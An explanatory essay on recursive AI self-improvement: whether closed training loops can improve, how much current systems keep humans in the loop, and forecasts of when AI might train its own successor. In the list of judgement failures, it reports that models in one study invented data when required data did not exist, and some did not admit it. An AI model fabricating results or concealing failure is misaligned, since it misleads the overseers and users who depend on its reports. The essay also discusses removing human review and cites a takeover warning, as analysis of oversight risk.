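Companies usually automate only part of this work. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax divides it. People plan the experiments and make the major decisions, while the company's M2.7 model monitors the training runs, reads the logs, fixes code and adjusts settings. The model's share amounts to 30 to 50 per cent of the team's daily work. M2.7 also rewrote a programming scaffold over 100 rounds without human involvement, and performance on MiniMax's own evaluations rose by 30 per cent.

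### Whether a closed system can improve at all

Salvaggio's comparison of an enclosed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker suggests a stronger objection, that a system cut off from the world cannot improve however clever it is. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A closed system has only the data it started with.
2. Processing data cannot add information about the world.
3. A system can become more capable only by gaining information about the world.
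4. So a closed system cannot become more capable.

Premise 2 is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *X* the data that bear on it, and *Y* anything a program computes from *X*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*),

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A program can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, for instance. But if two different plates would have left exactly the same blur, no amount of sharpening can tell them apart.

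The mistake is in premise 3. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, and anyone who has the number has, in the theorem's sense, all the information about which primes they are. Most people still have to work to find 83 and 97. The factors of a 600-digit product of two primes are just as fixed, but people might never find them.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the confusion to the classical theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already contain everything there is to know about chess, and the axioms of arithmetic contain every theorem that follows from them. A real player or mathematician has to work out the consequences. AlphaZero did this for chess, and what it learned takes up megabytes in its weights, although the rules and the learning program are both short.

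Not every computation produces something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rows of 64 cells, each of them on or off. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new state from its old state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a row would look like after 48 steps, under three different rules:

- Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern. The models learned it quickly and then had nothing left to learn.
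- Rule 30 produces rows that look random, and the models made no progress.
- Rule 54 produces a mixture of disorder and recognisable patterns. The models kept getting better as they used more computing.

Each rule takes eight bits to write down, so the difference comes from what happens when the rule runs. For a model that makes its own training data, Finzi and colleagues suggest using transformations that are hard to reverse, such as multiplying two primes, which is much easier than factoring the product. They found a similar effect in records of chess games. Models learned more structure when they saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it than when they saw the moves first.

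*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies this measure to models that set themselves programming puzzles. Stronger proposers mostly wrote puzzles that contained more to learn. But improving only the proposer can backfire, because a solver that falls behind may be able to learn less from the puzzles. The experiments are preliminary, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure counts how much structure a model picks up even if that structure is no use for a particular task, so a model could become very good at predicting rule 54 without getting any better at writing code.

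### Where the limit does bind

Suppose an AI system has to predict whether a newly cast steel bar will hold ten tonnes, and its records are equally consistent with a sound bar and one with a hidden crack. The system can calculate precisely how each bar would behave, but even a million hours of calculation would not help it determine which one it has.

A test removes the limit immediately. Suppose a scanner flags 90 per cent of cracked bars and 10 per cent of sound ones. If the chance of a crack was 50 per cent, one alarm raises it to 90 per cent, and a second independent alarm raises it to almost 99 per cent. Hanging ten tonnes from the bar would settle the question but might break the bar.

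Calculation could still do a lot for materials science. The strength of a flawless crystal can, at least in principle, be calculated from known physics without an experiment, much as the factors of 8,051 can be found by arithmetic. But a crack in a real sample depends on what happened in a particular furnace on a particular day, so somebody has to inspect the sample to find it.

Much of AI research is like factoring in this respect. Apart from hardware faults, the code, data and random numbers determine the outcome of a training run. A system with enough chips therefore needs no new information from outside the data centre to find out whether a change lowers the training error. The data-processing inequality doesn't stop a closed laboratory from discovering better ways to train models.

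Isolation would limit what those models could know. A laboratory that lost contact with the world in 2026 might build a successor that was far better at mathematics and at drawing conclusions from old medical papers. But the successor couldn't know which of two drugs works if the papers didn't contain enough evidence to tell, or how its users' wants had changed since 2026. It would need trials and users to find out, and it could learn no faster than those trials ran.

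Other theorists have tried to specify when a closed system can keep improving. Chen and colleagues describe two results that seem to conflict in their survey of 1,250 papers. Tom Schaul argues that a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. Hector Zenil argues that a system trained on its own output degenerates if the share of signal from outside shrinks towards zero.

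Whether Schaul's and Zenil's claims conflict depends on what counts as outside. Once built, a proof checker keeps giving correct verdicts without further contact with the world. If the checker counts as part of the system, then a closed system can get the feedback that Schaul requires. If it counts as an outside signal, the signal never fades and Zenil's condition for decline isn't met. Chen and colleagues think that theory predicts decline for purely closed loops, but that practical systems needn't be purely closed. Nobody has established how little outside signal is enough to prevent decline.

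### How closed present systems are

Chen and colleagues sort papers on self-improvement by what is being improved. In 393 papers, it is a system's behaviour after deployment, as when an agent revises its answers or its scaffold. Another 340 are about improving the model itself through further training, 318 are about improving the judge that scores the work, and 139 are about improving the research process. The other 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

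They also distinguish three degrees of closure. If an engineer approves each change that the code-writing model makes, a human is in the loop. If tests accept or reject the changes and the engineer only checks the result before release, the human is on the loop. In a closed loop, the system makes, tests and adopts changes with no human review. (The five-level scale of Duan and colleagues is mainly about who chooses the improvements, which is a separate matter.)

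Chen and colleagues say that nearly all the papers describe systems with a human on the loop and that closed systems are sparse in every category, though they give no count of the fully closed ones. They consider the most important missing system to be one that rewrites its own definition of "better" with nobody checking.

Early systems often had a model criticise its own answers with no other feedback, which worked badly. Newer ones nearly always use a test, a search result or some other external signal. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from three companies revised their own work ten times without any such signal. The changes shrank by 55 per cent over the ten rounds, and the models were mostly rephrasing. A single external check in the third round was enough to get them making substantive changes again.

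What limits these systems is mostly judgement, which fails in several different ways:

- *Self-written instructions can be useless.* In a test of reusable procedures for agents, those that people wrote raised success rates by 16.2 points, while those that models wrote made no measurable difference.
- *Models are too kind to research proposals.* Twelve leading models judged proposals from 1,099 conference submissions and rated them too optimistically to serve as a first filter.
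- *Models may invent results instead of reporting failure.* When an assignment required data that did not exist, all seven models in one study made the data up. They differed only in whether they admitted it.
- *Training can go wrong even with honest scores.* In one study of code-writing models, success rates climbed and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although real tests supplied the reward.

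Better judges would help with most of these, but not with noticing that a goal is out of date. A loop could make a model better every week at a programming language that customers are abandoning. The tests would be fair, the gains would be real, and nothing in the loop's records would look wrong. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what to evaluate as a separate problem from evaluating it well. They propose giving systems deliberately outdated goals and scoring whether the systems notice, and they say nobody has built such a test.

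The survey probably misses the most autonomous systems, because it covers only published papers and companies don't publish everything they run. One person sorted the papers, and the searches targeted some topics, so the shares above don't describe the whole field.

### What removing people would change

Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. He says progress speeds up as AI does more of the work because AI operates so much faster than people. If a person's review takes two days of a three-day cycle, removing it makes the cycle three times as fast, but the gain is much smaller if each change also has to wait for a long training run.

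The review also catches mistakes, which can otherwise build up over generations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives the example of a method for keeping models' behaviour in line with people's intentions that is 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation. If the errors multiply, accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations (0.999⁵⁰) and about 61 per cent after 500. These figures are too low if later generations correct earlier errors, and too high if a flawed model makes its successor's flaws harder to find. Aguirre says building such a process is probably the worst idea in human history.

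### When AI might build a successor by itself

Published forecasts mostly concern AI doing the researchers' work while people still pay for the electricity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, based his forecast on public evidence. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months, including in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the Q3.5 update in his newsletter, thezvi, with *Quickly, There’s No Time*. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, before most of the evidence in the other forecasts existed.

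| Date | Source | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 | None stated with the figure |
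| May 2026 | Clark | A leading model can train its own successor autonomously | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Current trends in AI continue |
| 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| 18 November 2026 | thezvi | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No slowdown |

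OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but this target doesn't include a probability of success. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance both deep learning and alignment. Even if OpenAI reaches that goal, people could still decide which of the model's projects get chips.

### Disagreements about definitions

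People could still be useful after a company reaches the milestone in the November forecasts, which the AI Futures Project calls a superhuman AI researcher. Say a company's human researchers alone produce 100 units of progress a year, its AI researchers alone produce 120, and the two together produce 300. The company has reached the milestone because it would keep the AI researchers if it had to choose between the two groups. But firing its human researchers would cut its progress by more than half.

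Clark's milestone is easier in one respect, because a model that trained a slightly better successor by itself would meet it even if human researchers could have done the job faster. Any company whose AI researchers alone outperform the best people must also be able to build a successor without human help, so Clark's milestone should come no later than the AI Futures Project's. Yet his 30 per cent for 2027 is lower than the AI Futures Project's "likely". The definitions can't explain that gap. The remaining explanations are the evidence that arrived in the six months between the forecasts and how each side weighed it.

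The AI Impacts date is much later partly because "every task" includes surgery and plumbing. Wording had an even larger effect within the survey, where the date for a 50 per cent chance moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question asked when machines could take over every occupation instead of every task. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

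METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* is more about how fast AI research could speed up than whether it could run without people. According to its introduction, agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends hold. The experts and superforecasters it surveyed gave low probabilities to a threefold acceleration by 2029. Such an acceleration could happen with people still in charge, so the forecasts are little help in estimating when the process could run without them.

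### Disagreements about evidence

Clark bases his case on engineering because he thinks, like Anthropic, that the field rarely needs great insights to advance. He argues that AI can already do much or perhaps all of that engineering. He also cites less favourable results, including a benchmark in which agents post-train small models. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions trained by companies' own researchers. Shi and colleagues' system later came within a point of the best human entry in its competition, but the tasks were different, so the two results don't show a trend.

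Clark kept his estimate for 2027 to 30 per cent because of doubts about AI's creativity. He noted that mathematicians had tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. That evidence was soon out of date, because by 1 December Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* could cite a mathematical problem that AI had helped to settle after 87 years. But proofs can be checked, so success with them is a poor guide to whether AI can choose good research questions.

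Clark also says that if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, that will show a fundamental deficiency in current methods. This seems too strong, because a shortage of chips or a deliberate pause could also delay it, or the same methods could simply need a few more years.

The AI Futures Project relies more on extrapolation, which makes its dates sensitive to a few inputs. Kokotajlo had required an automated coder to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that take a person three years. In April, he cut that to one year. If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, as he estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

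In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If *u* is the speed-up, they estimate how long *u* − 1 takes to double. For an engineer who works twice as fast with AI, *u* − 1 is 1. From there, the speed-up would reach ninefold after a year if the doubling time were four months, and fivefold if it were six. This method avoids guessing about task lengths but requires measuring how much faster people really work, which is difficult.

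METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts more than anything else that year. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50 per cent. By 10 November everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They based the 1.7 on METR's central guesses that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the speedup.

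However, the same calculation applied to METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI contribution of 1.2- to 2.1-fold, so the five-month lead is much less certain than it sounds.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz has also moved his own forecast earlier, but he worries that others are overreacting. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

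Naam rejects the extrapolations themselves, and says the gap between them and real work at OpenAI and Google is widening. He and the AI Futures Project disagree about the evidence because they are looking at different measurements of similar models. Kinniment and colleagues at METR, whose benchmark he criticises, wrote two days earlier that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Neither the benchmarks nor Naam's data cover agents trying to produce a leading model on their own.

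Forecasters who agree about the technology can still give different dates if only one of them assumes that nobody slows down. A forecaster might give a superhuman AI researcher a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and see a 25 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. Their overall estimate would be 0.75 × 60, or 45 per cent. OpenAI's pauses in training during 2026 show that slowdowns are possible, although a two-week pause would hardly change such a forecast.
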